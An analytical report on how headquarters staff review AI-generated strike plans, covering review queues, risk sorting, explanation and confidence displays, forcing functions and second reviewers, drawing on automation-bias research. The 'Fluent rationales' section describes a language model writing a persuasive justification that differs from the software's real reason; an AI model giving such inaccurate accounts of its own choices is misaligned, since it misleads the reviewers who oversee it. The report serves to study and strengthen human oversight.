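A headquarters with more plans than it can check can let them queue, sort them by risk, add reviewers or slow the software down. If it does none of these, reviewers will probably keep up by spending less time on each plan.

A queue works well for a short burst of plans. Suppose half of the 1,000 targets arrive in the first four hours and the rest arrive evenly over the next 20. Reviewers in ten seats can check 42 plans an hour, so 332 plans are waiting when the burst ends, and the last of them waits about eight hours. The backlog doesn't clear until almost the end of the day.

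A warehouse will probably still be there after eight hours in the review queue, but the delay can make striking it more dangerous to civilians. A strike planned for 03:00, when a shop is closed, may slip to 11:00, when it has customers. Each plan in the queue therefore needs an expiry time, after which staff check the timing and the evidence again. A strike on a mobile launcher can't be delayed eight hours, so urgent targets need a dedicated reviewer.

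Sorting by risk requires fewer reviewers but lets more errors through than checking everything thoroughly. As an invented example, suppose 20 of the 1,000 targets are flawed, a ten-minute check catches 80% of flaws and a two-minute check catches 40%. Giving every target the ten-minute check would miss 4 flaws on average, while sorting would miss 12 if it sent all the flawed targets to the two-minute check.

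| Arrangement | Seats | Flawed targets approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes for every target | 10 | 4 |
| Ten minutes for the riskiest 200, which include 12 of the flawed ones, and two minutes for the rest | 4 | About 7 |
| The same times, but the 200 include only 4 of the flawed ones, as a random choice would | 4 | About 10 |
| Two minutes for every target | 2 | 12 |

With good sorting, reviewers in four seats stop about 13 of the 20 flawed targets, and reviewers in ten seats stop 16. Adding two seats to the arrangement with the fewest seats stops only about two more flawed targets if the sorting is useless. The headquarters could find out whether its sorting works by running random ten-minute checks on targets sorted as safe.

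Adding reviewers is the most direct answer, but it is slow and expensive. The 30 people in the 1,000-target case would outnumber the XVIII Airborne Corps' whole targeting cell. More computing power can double the software's output, but doubling the review requires another 30 people who understand weapons, imagery and the law. Planners who no longer draft by hand are the obvious recruits, but a headquarters that has already cut their posts to save money can't reassign them.

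Slowing the software keeps reviews at a fixed length. With four seats and ten-minute reviews, the headquarters can handle about 17 plans an hour, or 400 a day, and the software can release each new plan as a reviewer becomes free. The other 600 targets wait or drop off the list. If some of them are launchers that will fire on friendly troops, the delay could lead to deaths, and the commander may reasonably accept shorter checks for those. For fixed targets such as warehouses, limiting the rate usually only delays the strikes, and how carefully people check each one no longer depends on the software's speed.

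## Which explanations and confidence displays help a reviewer catch errors

An explanation, meaning anything the software shows in support of its advice, helps most when it gives the reviewer more time to check that advice. A reviewer who has two minutes for pairing 17 may spend most of them finding the target record. If the approval screen already shows the record's date and a recent image, the reviewer can spend that time looking at the building. But an explanation can also make people accept more advice without making them any better at telling good advice from bad.

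### More acceptance or better judgement

Psychologists separate the two effects with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of sound pairings approved) − z(share of flawed pairings approved)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A reviewer who approves sound and flawed pairings equally often has a d′ of zero, and a higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling them apart. The table gives invented figures for a reviewer who sees one flawed pairing in 40.

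| Screen | Sound pairings rejected | Flawed pairings approved | d′ | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20% | 40% | 1.1 | 79.5% |
| Explanation that only persuades | 10% | 58% | 1.1 | 88.8% |
| Explanation that exposes flaws | 20% | 20% | 1.7 | 80.0% |
| Explanation that confirms sound pairings | 8% | 40% | 1.7 | 91.2% |

Because 39 pairings in 40 are sound, the persuasive explanation scores far higher on overall accuracy than the one that exposes flaws, even though the reviewer approves 58% of the flawed pairings with it. In the last row the reviewer's judgement has improved, but the only effect is that the reviewer approves more sound pairings, and the warehouse is as likely to be approved as before.

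Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations mostly persuaded people to accept an AI's answers, whether or not they were right. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so blind agreement would not produce the best score. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no significant gain over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Some of the explanations came from human experts, so poor machine-made explanations can't fully account for the result.

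Earlier studies were more encouraging, but Bansal and colleagues point out that the AI in them was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people classified hotel reviews as fake or genuine with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help. The AI alone reached 87%, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have looked like an improvement.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often don't make decisions more accurate. In one of the studies they describe, radiologists were given heatmaps that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps encouraged over-diagnosis, probably because the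 radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest.

### One pairing in six formats

Most of the formats designers can choose from would not reveal the error in pairing 17. In this example, the target record was last confirmed five months ago, and the enemy emptied the building a month later.

| Format | What the screen might show for pairing 17 | Does it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
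| Bare score | "Confidence 96%" | No |
| Confidence over time | A flat line at 96% | Only if the software lowers its confidence as records age |
| Written rationale | "Ammunition store supplying enemy artillery" | Only if the reviewer knows something that contradicts it |
| Source data with dates | "Record confirmed five months ago. Newest image: six days ago" | Yes, if the reviewer opens the image and it shows the new use |
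| Constraints met and broken | "In range. Not on no-strike list. Civilian harm below limit" | Only if the list includes a limit on the record's age |
| Next-best plan | "Alternative: same target, different aircraft" | No, because both plans assume the same building |

### Scores and changing confidence

A confidence score alone gives the reviewer nothing to check. Pairing 17 can score 96% because the building matches the description in the record, but the score doesn't show who uses the building now. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image had more blue or more orange dots. An aid gave its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage. None of these formats improved people's use of the aid.

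Confidence displays that update with the situation did help pilots. McGuirl and Sarter had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with an aid for detecting and handling ice. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and half saw its confidence updated as they flew. Those who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. Some of this benefit would not carry over to commanders, who can't reverse a strike after the weapon has hit. But a drop in confidence could prompt a recall while the aircraft is still on its way.

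In the main experiment of *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, showing the software's confidence made no overall difference to accuracy. The 131 students each completed 200 missions in which they chose one of two unmanned vehicles, with advice that was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw a label that read "highly confident" when the advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" when it was right 60% of the time. They did use the label, rejecting more wrong advice when the software was only somewhat confident, but they also rejected more right advice.

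The two results are easier to reconcile given how often the advice was right at each confidence level. In the icing study, high-confidence advice was right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, as some did. If both kinds of advice are equally common and a person who rejects one option always takes the other, rejecting the icing aid's low-confidence advice instead of following everything would raise accuracy from 57% to 82%. Under the same assumptions, rejecting the vehicle aid's low-confidence advice would lower accuracy from 75% to 65%. The students' label could therefore help only if it led them to check more carefully.

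A wrong strike can do far more harm than a sound one does good, so a 60% confidence label would give a commander more reason than the students to check the evidence before deciding.

None of this helps with pairing 17 while the software's confidence score is high for a bad reason. A designer could make the score fall as the record ages. If a tenth of such records go out of date each month, only 59% are still right after five months, and the flat line at 96% would instead fall steeply. The headquarters would need to estimate how fast its records go out of date, which it could do by rechecking a random sample of old ones.

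### A stated reason and its age

The US Army Research Laboratory ran two experiments that closely resemble the problem of the outdated record (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017, *Agent Reasoning Transparency*). In each experiment, 60 participants recruited through a Florida university guided a three-vehicle convoy through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats. Software proposed a detour 18 times and was wrong six times. Messages from command reported whether a threat on the original route was real or had cleared, so participants could have made every decision correctly without the software.

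One group saw only the proposal. A second also saw a short reason, such as a possible roadside bomb, and a third saw both the reason and how many hours ago the software had received the underlying report. The map showed possible dangers only on the original route in the first experiment, but the second experiment added them to the detour and used longer reasons.

| What the software showed | Wrong proposals accepted, map of one route | Wrong proposals accepted, map of both routes |
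|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | 3.25 of 6 (54%) | 1.00 of 6 (17%) |
| Proposal and reason | 1.14 of 6 (19%) | 0.90 of 6 (15%) |
| Proposal, reason and age of report | 2.65 of 6 (44%) | 1.50 of 6 (25%) |

In the first experiment, a short reason cut the acceptance of wrong proposals by about two-thirds without significantly increasing the rejection of right ones, which suggests better judgement and not just more suspicion. A likely cause is that the reason named a particular danger, which participants could check against a message saying the danger had cleared. The same format would help with pairing 17 if the reviewer had read a report that the enemy had left the warehouse. Without such a report, the reviewer would learn only that the software classifies the building as an ammunition store.

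Adding the report's age undid much of the gain, which complicates the case for showing dates on the approval screen. The researchers had added the age to encourage people to question the information. They think it created ambiguity and that participants responded by deferring to the software. A four-hour-old report might be out of date or might still be the best available, and its age alone isn't enough to tell which. In the second experiment, the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant.

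The date of a target record could cause the same confusion. "Confirmed five months ago" means little to a commander who doesn't know how long such records usually stay accurate. A clearer line would be "Confirmed five months ago, limit 30 days, newer image available", with the image one click away. The reviewer could then see that the record is past its limit and check the newer image. None of the experiments described here tested such a line, so a headquarters should try it with seeded errors before relying on it. Seeing source data made soldiers in *Black Box Warfare* more willing to approve the software's strikes, but that result doesn't show whether they caught more bad ones.

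In the first experiment, the group that saw only the reason made the fewest wrong acceptances but rated the software lowest for trust and usability. Wright and colleagues suggest that these participants were more critical of the software's proposals. A headquarters that picks the display its staff like best could therefore end up with the one that leads them to check least.

### Fluent rationales

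A language model could turn "ammunition store" into a well-written paragraph about enemy supply lines and the weapon's effect on a steel roof. The paragraph would be more persuasive than the two words, but it would be based on the same five-month-old record. It would also take longer to read, and a reviewer might reasonably mistake the extra detail for extra evidence.

The stated reason may also differ from the real one. Suppose an algorithm assigns an aircraft to the warehouse because no other aircraft is free, and a separate language model writes the justification. The model might write that the aircraft's weapon suits the building, which could be true even though it didn't influence the choice. A reviewer could confirm that claim without learning whether a better aircraft would be free an hour later.

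An auditor can test whether a stated rationale reflects the software's actual reason by changing one input in a copy of the plan. For example, if the rationale cites the weapon's effect on steel roofs, but the software still proposes the same weapon when the target is changed to a concrete bunker, the roof probably wasn't the reason. Reviewers can't run such tests during a shift, so a safer format for them is a short list of claims, each linked to a dated image or report, because a claim without a link is then easy to spot.

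Longer or more varied explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch errors. Among the studies that Romeo and Conti summarise, one by Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations increased mental effort and made the advice harder to process. Naiseh and colleagues found that offering several kinds of explanation did not significantly improve detection of wrong advice. Jacobs and colleagues found that very simple explanations can also do harm, as those with little information made people most vulnerable to wrong advice. The short reason in the convoy experiment worked better, perhaps because participants already had the information they needed to test it.

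### Constraints and alternatives

Research on software that helps one person direct several unmanned vehicles has tested more detailed displays, which researchers call transparent if they show what the software is trying to do, why it gives its advice and what it expects to happen. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested three levels of transparency with software that offered a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. In each block of eight missions, the software was wrong three times because of outside information such as intelligence or the commander's intent. Performance and trust rose with transparency, and participants took no longer and reported no higher workload.

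In the 2024 experiment with 131 students, the fuller display had a bar graph for each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, with symbols for the conditions the software had taken into account, such as rain. When the software overlooked a condition, its symbol was missing from the graph but still appeared on the map, so a student could find the error by comparing the two. With this display, d′ rose and correct decisions were faster. The gain in d′ came from students accepting more of the right advice, as in the last row of the invented table. They didn't reject any more of the wrong advice. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people with a more transparent display in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues rejected less wrong advice and had poorer judgement overall.

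A list of constraints has the same weakness, because it is hard to notice that something is missing. Pairing 17 meets every listed constraint because nobody told the software to limit the age of a record. The list would be more useful if it also showed what the software had not checked. An entry such as "Current use of building: not checked" takes two seconds to read and would point the reviewer to the one question that matters.

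Comparing a plan with the next-best one can discourage people from accepting the first option too quickly. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues tested two ways of highlighting words in beer reviews. One marked only words that supported the AI's answer, and the other marked words that supported each possible answer. Highlighting both sides made people less likely to follow wrong advice than highlighting one side did, but it gave worse results overall. Neither version significantly changed the accuracy of the human-AI team compared with showing only the AI's answer and its confidence.

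The convoy experiments suggest that evidence about the alternative matters more than the software's explanation of its choice. Among people who were shown no explanation, those with a map of both routes accepted an average of 1.00 wrong proposals, compared with 3.25 for those with a map of one. The group with both routes also spent about 11 seconds on each wrong proposal, compared with four for the other group. But judging by their overall scores, they also rejected nearly four of the 12 right proposals, so they may have become more sceptical in general as well as better informed.

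In the warehouse case, a comparison helps only if it presents the right alternative. Comparing a strike tonight with a six-hour wait for a new image would make the commander consider what the image might show. A choice between two aircraft would not lead the commander to question the building as a target.

No explanation of the plan will reveal a target that the plan leaves out. Romeo and Conti cite a 2024 study by Matzen and colleagues, in which people found it harder to notice an AI's missed targets than its false alarms. To find a launcher that the software never flagged, someone has to look at the video without relying on the software's boxes.

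### When checking is worth the effort

Differences in how much effort it takes to check the advice may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) argues that overreliance is at least partly "a strategic choice", in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In the experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard, because using the explanation was then easier than working out the answer. Overreliance rose when the explanation was hard to understand and fell when a correct answer earned a bonus. People also gave up money to have an AI with clearer explanations.

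A simple calculation shows what this could mean for a reviewer. A check is worth making if

chance of a flaw × chance that the check finds it × value of finding it > time the check takes

Suppose one pairing in 40 is flawed and a check finds 80% of flaws. If each check takes five minutes, a reviewer spends an average of 250 minutes for each flaw caught. If a dated image on the approval screen makes an equally good check possible in 20 seconds, the average drops to about 17 minutes. Saving a shop full of customers is worth far more than 250 minutes of work, but a tired reviewer with a long queue may still skip the five-minute check. Evidence needs to be even easier to check when the software is better, because each flaw takes longer to find. If only one pairing in 200 is flawed, catching one takes an average of about 21 hours with five-minute checks and 83 minutes with 20-second checks.

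Some claims are much easier to check than others. When the software proposes a missile for a mobile launcher and shows the flight time, a controller can confirm in seconds that six minutes is less than the 15 minutes available. Finding the best of 12 missiles by hand would take far longer, so showing the flight time saves work. But a written rationale does not make it faster to check whether a building is an ammunition store, unless the rationale leads straight to the evidence.

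An explanation can also lead reviewers to skip the check it was meant to support. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* describes an experiment in which people could pay to verify the software's advice with a calculator. They verified more, and rejected more wrong advice, when the stakes were high. A more transparent display led them to verify less, and their decisions were no more accurate. An auditor should therefore record how often reviewers open the underlying evidence before and after a new display is introduced, because a drop could mean they are reading the explanation instead.

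People may also stop studying explanations when the software is usually right. In an earlier experiment described in the 2024 paper, Gegoff and colleagues told participants how reliable the advice would be in each block of missions. The fuller display helped participants reject wrong advice in low-reliability blocks but not in high-reliability ones. Gegoff and colleagues suspect participants didn't examine the display closely when they expected the advice to be right. Reviewers of a plan with one flaw in 40 pairings would have the same expectation.

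### Explanations under time pressure

A good display doesn't make up for too little time. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about unmanned vehicles. Participants used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds. A more transparent display improved accuracy, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline. A headquarters that adds explanations and then halves the review time could lose the benefit.

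When time is short, reading explanations leaves less time to examine the evidence. Suppose a commander has 20 minutes to review 40 pairings, or 30 seconds each. A 100-word rationale takes about 25 seconds to read, which leaves five seconds for the image. A line giving the record's date and its limit takes about three seconds, which leaves 27. Long rationales and comparisons of alternatives belong in the ten-minute review, where the reviewer has time to question them.

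Even 27 seconds may not be enough for a commander to tell an ammunition store from a furniture shop, but the commander doesn't have to decide in that time. If the screen shows that the record has passed its age limit, the commander can take pairing 17 out of the plan, approve the others and have an analyst look at the warehouse later.

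## Making the reviewer form a judgement before accepting the machine's

An explanation helps only a reviewer who studies it. Some designers therefore require a step, such as writing down an answer or waiting, before the approve button works. Psychologists call these devices cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose. In experiments, such devices have reduced how often people accept wrong advice, but their effect depends heavily on what evidence the reviewer has and what happens when the reviewer and the software disagree.

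### Five procedures applied to pairing 17

The most demanding procedure requires the reviewer to judge first. The screen shows the building's location, the latest images and the original intelligence reports, but hides the label "ammunition store" and the proposed strike. The reviewer records what the building seems to be and whether to strike it. The software's proposal appears only after that, and the log keeps both answers. A reviewer who has just written "shop or depot, vans at the dock" is likely to notice that the proposal says something different, but one who has seen only the five-month-old record will write "ammunition store" too.

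*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), a War on the Rocks article by a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, proposes a lighter version. The software shows its recommendation immediately but hides the confidence score until the analyst has recorded an initial judgement. For pairing 17, this would initially hide the 96% score but still show the misleading label.

A delay keeps the machine's proposal off the screen for, say, 30 seconds so that the reviewer can look at the evidence first. This adds 20 minutes over 40 pairings, and the reviewer could still use that time for messages instead.

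A specific question, such as "What is at the loading dock in the newest image?", requires a fact that isn't in the plan, so the reviewer has to open the image to answer. "Have you verified the target?" is much weaker, because anyone can answer yes without opening anything.

Reviewers can also state what would make the plan wrong. For pairing 17, a good answer would be "The enemy has moved out since the date of the record", which gives the reviewer something to look for. Talbert instead proposes that the decision-maker state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria now. A one-sentence justification is easier to give without thinking, because the reviewer can copy the software's reason.

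Finally, the software can present two plans without marking either as better. The plans have to differ in substance. For example, one could be to strike the warehouse tonight, and the other to photograph it at dawn and then decide.

### Forced thinking about carbohydrates

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs in which people made their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked for it. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

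| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The last column combines the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another. On questions where the AI's advice was wrong, these designs prevented some of the harm, but people with no AI still did far better.

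Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that the forcing designs made people less accurate when the AI was right. Judging from the averages, accuracy on those questions seems to have fallen from about 72% to 67%. If the same changes applied to a plan with one flaw in 40 pairings, reviewers would reject about ten more sound pairings for each extra flaw they caught. This is a rough estimate from a task about food. Delaying ten strikes may be justified to spare a shop full of customers, but not to avoid a slightly inefficient choice of aircraft.

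Participants found the forcing designs more complex, rating their complexity 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64 for advice shown at once. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but these differences were not statistically significant. People who gave a design lower ratings for trust and preference tended to do better with it when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and concluded that those who enjoy it benefited more. But when the AI was wrong, both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient, from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy thinking and from 9% to 26% among the others. When they also had to find the best replacement, those who enjoy thinking improved from 2% to 11%, while the others' rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Only those who enjoy thinking liked the forcing designs significantly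 less than plain advice, so a headquarters can't assume that its most thoughtful officers will welcome the procedure.

### What happens to the first judgement

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, studied whether people judge differently when they see an AI's advice before or after making their own judgement. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. The AI's assessment agreed with the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the last. Half judged each case before seeing the assessment, and half judged it afterwards.

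In the last case, 66% of those who judged first were right before seeing the AI's wrong assessment, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. When the judge-first group then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43% gave the right answer, against 34% of the other group at the same step, and that difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, 31% of the judge-first group and 30% of the other group were right in all three misleading cases.

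In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong verdict outright. Since there were just three possible answers, another 67 must have settled on "medium". That counted as an error in the experiment, but in a strike review it might be enough to prevent the strike, provided that a reviewer who is unsure has to remove the pairing from the plan.

A more recent study is somewhat more encouraging. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Those who chose before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to repeat a misleading one in their final answers, and the advantage appeared mainly when the AI was wrong. Choosing a reason as well as a plan may have given them more to compare with the AI's answer than a one-word rating of guilt would.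 If so, a reviewer should record a reason along with the verdict.

Judging first can also entrench mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 people's first answers differed from the AI's. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching, even after the researchers adjusted for whether the person and the AI were right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), however, pathology experts still moved on average about halfway from their own estimates to the AI's, and further under time stress.

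A headquarters could prevent this drift by not letting reviewers revise their first answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule in which a person and an AI judge separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated the rule with people's answers from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. The person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. The rule was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice, but about 12 points less often when the AI was wrong.

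The rule does badly when the AI is wrong, because both people have to be right to overrule it. Those are the cases that matter most in a strike review. Suppose each person, judging independently, would object to 70% of flawed pairings and 30% of sound ones. The rule would stop 49% of flawed pairings and 9% of sound ones. With a single reviewer whose objection was enough, the headquarters would stop 70% of flawed pairings but also 30% of sound ones. For strikes that could kill civilians, it is safer to remove a pairing when a reviewer records an objection, and to keep it out until somebody finds evidence that answers the objection.

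*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports that combining separate judgements appears to work only if people and the AI make different mistakes. If the reviewer and the software rely on the same outdated target record, their agreement about pairing 17 adds no evidence, even if the reviewer judged the pairing independently.

### Questions about assumptions, and checklists

The closest test of making reviewers think about a whole plan used writing tasks. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review AI-generated plans and the drafts based on them. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to say what a step in the plan assumed, a second had to say what would happen if the most critical step changed or failed, a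 third answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted significantly fewer flawed plans than those who answered the "what if" question. Neither group differed significantly from the control group in the simple comparisons. But in a statistical model that adjusted for individual differences, the assumptions question seems to have more than halved the odds of an accurate verdict compared with no question.

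That model's outcome is probably reversed. It ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order to the raw results, and it shows people doing better on flawed plans than on sound ones, which also contradicts the raw results. If the model actually predicted wrong verdicts instead of right ones, the assumptions question helped considerably. Someone would need to rerun the analysis to be sure.

In separate interviews with 12 people, both questions often led participants back to source material they had skipped. A question about pairing 17 should do the same. "What does this strike assume about who uses the building?" directs the reviewer to the imagery, while "What if the strike failed?" directs the reviewer to the weapon.

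A checklist is a fixed series of such questions. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which aids used at the moment of decision, a category that includes checklists, improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested a written warning, among other things, but not a checklist, despite its title. Ninety-three people, mostly students, each chose five of ten job applicants for two posts, using a dashboard that misjudged three applicants for each post.

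People who had read that the dashboard might be wrong opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information in the first task, against 8 in the control group. They did not choose significantly better applicants, but they rated their own decisions more highly. Every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, so there was little room for improvement. Still, extra clicks and greater confidence are poor evidence that a review has improved. On a checklist for pairing 17, the reviewer should record the date of the newest image and what it shows, so that an auditor can compare both with the image.

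### Options the commander never sees

All of these procedures begin with what the software shows. Suppose it detects 200 possible targets and puts 40 in the plan. It discards a mobile launcher aimed at the commander's own troops because a blurred image gave the launcher a low confidence score. The commander could judge all 40 pairings perfectly and still not learn about the launcher.

Talbert calls this the triage trap and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the commander never sees the alternatives. The distinction is useful but less sharp than Talbert suggests, because automation bias also includes omission errors. A more careful review could have caught the mistake if the staff could have found the launcher in the drone video, but not if they had no access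 to the video or the discarded targets.

Talbert's own example is an error that people could recover from. In a training exercise, an AI monitoring hotel cameras lost track of a disguised role-player and gave the relevant camera a low priority. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven walk. If the system had deleted low-priority footage, the analyst could not have done this.

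Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when software must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its uncertainty. A headquarters could start by having reviewers look at a random sample of discarded targets. If eight of the 160 were discarded by mistake, a sample of ten has about a 41% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 30 about an 82% chance. At two minutes each, reviewing 30 targets takes an hour. Checking ten per plan and adding up the results over many plans would show whether the filter is discarding too much, though it would often miss a particular launcher.

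The approval screen could also state the filter's rules and how many targets each one removed:

| Reason for leaving the target out | Targets |
|---|---|
| Out of range | 61 |
| On the no-strike list | 12 |
| Expected harm to civilians above the limit | 17 |
| Confidence below 80% | 70 |

A commander who sees the last row can ask whether any of the 70 might be launchers. Asking takes seconds and doesn't depend on luck, but it works only if the software shows the true reasons. A rule can also remove a good option because the data behind it are wrong, as with the filtered list in missile retargeting.

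Neither check can reveal a target that the software never detected or an option it never generated, such as sending a drone to look first. To find these, a few staff officers can draft part of the plan themselves from imagery and reports before they see the software's version. Even if their draft is no better overall, it may include a launcher that the software's plan lacks, and somebody can then find out why. Drafting all 40 pairings by hand would use up much of the time the software saves, so the officers might cover only one district or the five most urgent targets.

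### Which pairings justify the delay

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that forcing a person to take part in every decision can add to the load on people under stress and so make accidents more likely. Kahn's example is F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Talbert accepts that missile defence requires giving up some safeguards.

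Prompts also lose their effect when people answer them by habit. *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, notes that forcing functions made automation bias worse in some studies. It also mentions alert fatigue, in which physicians stop paying attention to frequent warnings. A reviewer who must answer the same question for all 40 pairings will find nothing wrong 39 times. If the headquarters asks it only about the six oldest target records, and the warehouse is among them, the question exposes a problem one time in six.

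Buçinca and colleagues likewise suggest saving the most effective designs for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Judging first makes most sense when a mistake could kill civilians, the strike can wait, and the reviewer has evidence that doesn't come from the software's own conclusions. Without such evidence the reviewer is only guessing, and it would be better to order a new image. For the 40-target plan, the work might look like this:

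| What the reviewer examines | Procedure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 buildings with records past their age limit | Judge first from recent images and record a reason | 30 minutes |
| 12 other buildings | Answer one question about the newest image | 12 minutes |
| 2 mobile launchers | Answer one question, with a short deadline | 2 minutes |
| 20 military positions with fresh imagery | Read through as part of the whole plan | 10 minutes |
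| 10 discarded targets | Check whether the filter was right | 20 minutes |

This takes 74 minutes, whereas judging all 40 pairings first, at five minutes each, would take 200. Pairing 17 is in the top row because of the age of its record.

The headquarters can use the log to check whether the questions have become a formality. If a reviewer enters "no change" within four seconds for building after building, the question takes up time without making anyone open the image. The headquarters should then reword it or ask it less often.

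## Second reviewers, teams and the spreading of responsibility

A headquarters that doubts whether one reviewer will catch enough flawed pairings can add a second. How much this helps depends on whether the two people check independently. Experiments suggest that people check less when they know someone else is also checking.

### How two checks combine

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of flawed pairings. If they work independently, meaning that the second reviewer's chance of missing a flaw doesn't depend on whether the first missed it, together they miss 30% of 30%, or 9%.

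| Arrangement | Calculation | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | – | 30% |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.3 × 0.3 | 9% |
| Two reviewers who each relax and miss half | 0.5 × 0.5 | 25% |
| A second reviewer who sees the first's approval and catches only 30% of what is left | 0.3 × 0.7 | 21% |

Every pair in the table catches more flaws than the single reviewer. Two equally relaxed reviewers would do worse than one careful reviewer only if each missed more than about 55% of flaws. But the second reviewer takes as much time as the first. For every 100 flaws, a second reviewer who defers to the first approval catches nine more, compared with 21 more for one who reviews independently.

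A second reviewer also adds false rejections if either person can remove a pairing. If each rejects 10% of sound pairings, the two together reject 19%, or about seven of the 39 sound pairings in the 40-target plan instead of four.

Reviewers can also miss the same flaws without influencing each other, because some flaws are harder to see. Suppose that 20 of 100 flaws are invisible on the approval screen, and that each reviewer misses ten of the other 80. Each misses 30% overall, but together they miss about 21%, because neither can see the 20 hidden flaws. In general, two equally good reviewers who don't influence each other jointly miss

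(average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate from flaw to flaw

Here that is 0.09 + 0.12. Ten more reviewers looking at the same screen would still miss the 20 hidden flaws, but one with last week's imagery might find some.

Adding people can make a review worse. Suppose a single reviewer misses 30% of flaws, and each extra reviewer lowers everybody's catch rate by 15 percentage points. Two reviewers together then miss 20%, three miss 22% and four miss 32%. According to *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), Sagan reached a similar result in a 2004 article on guards at nuclear sites, where teams of two or three did better than a single person but larger teams did worse.

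### Pairs who monitor a machine

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested whether a second person reduces automation bias. Skitka's report to NASA appears to describe the same experiment. In it, 144 students, 48 alone and 96 in pairs, did the flight-monitoring task from the 1999 study with an aid that failed to report six events and gave six wrong directives. In each pair, the "pilot" steered and pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the gauges and the map while working through multiplication problems.

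The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across all conditions, people followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives (54%) and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%). If people alone followed 54% of wrong directives and a partner gave each one an equally good independent check, pairs would have followed about 29%. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected such a drop, though it could have missed a small benefit. The co-pilots also had sums to do and could act only by alerting the pilot, so the pairs never had two full checks.

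Evidence from professional pilots is weaker. Cymek and colleagues cite a 2001 study of aircrews by Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell as finding no obvious benefit from teamwork. Skitka's NASA report describes a companion study with pilots, probably the same one, that included only two-person crews. If they are the same, the study shows that crews still made these errors, but it had no single pilots to compare them with.

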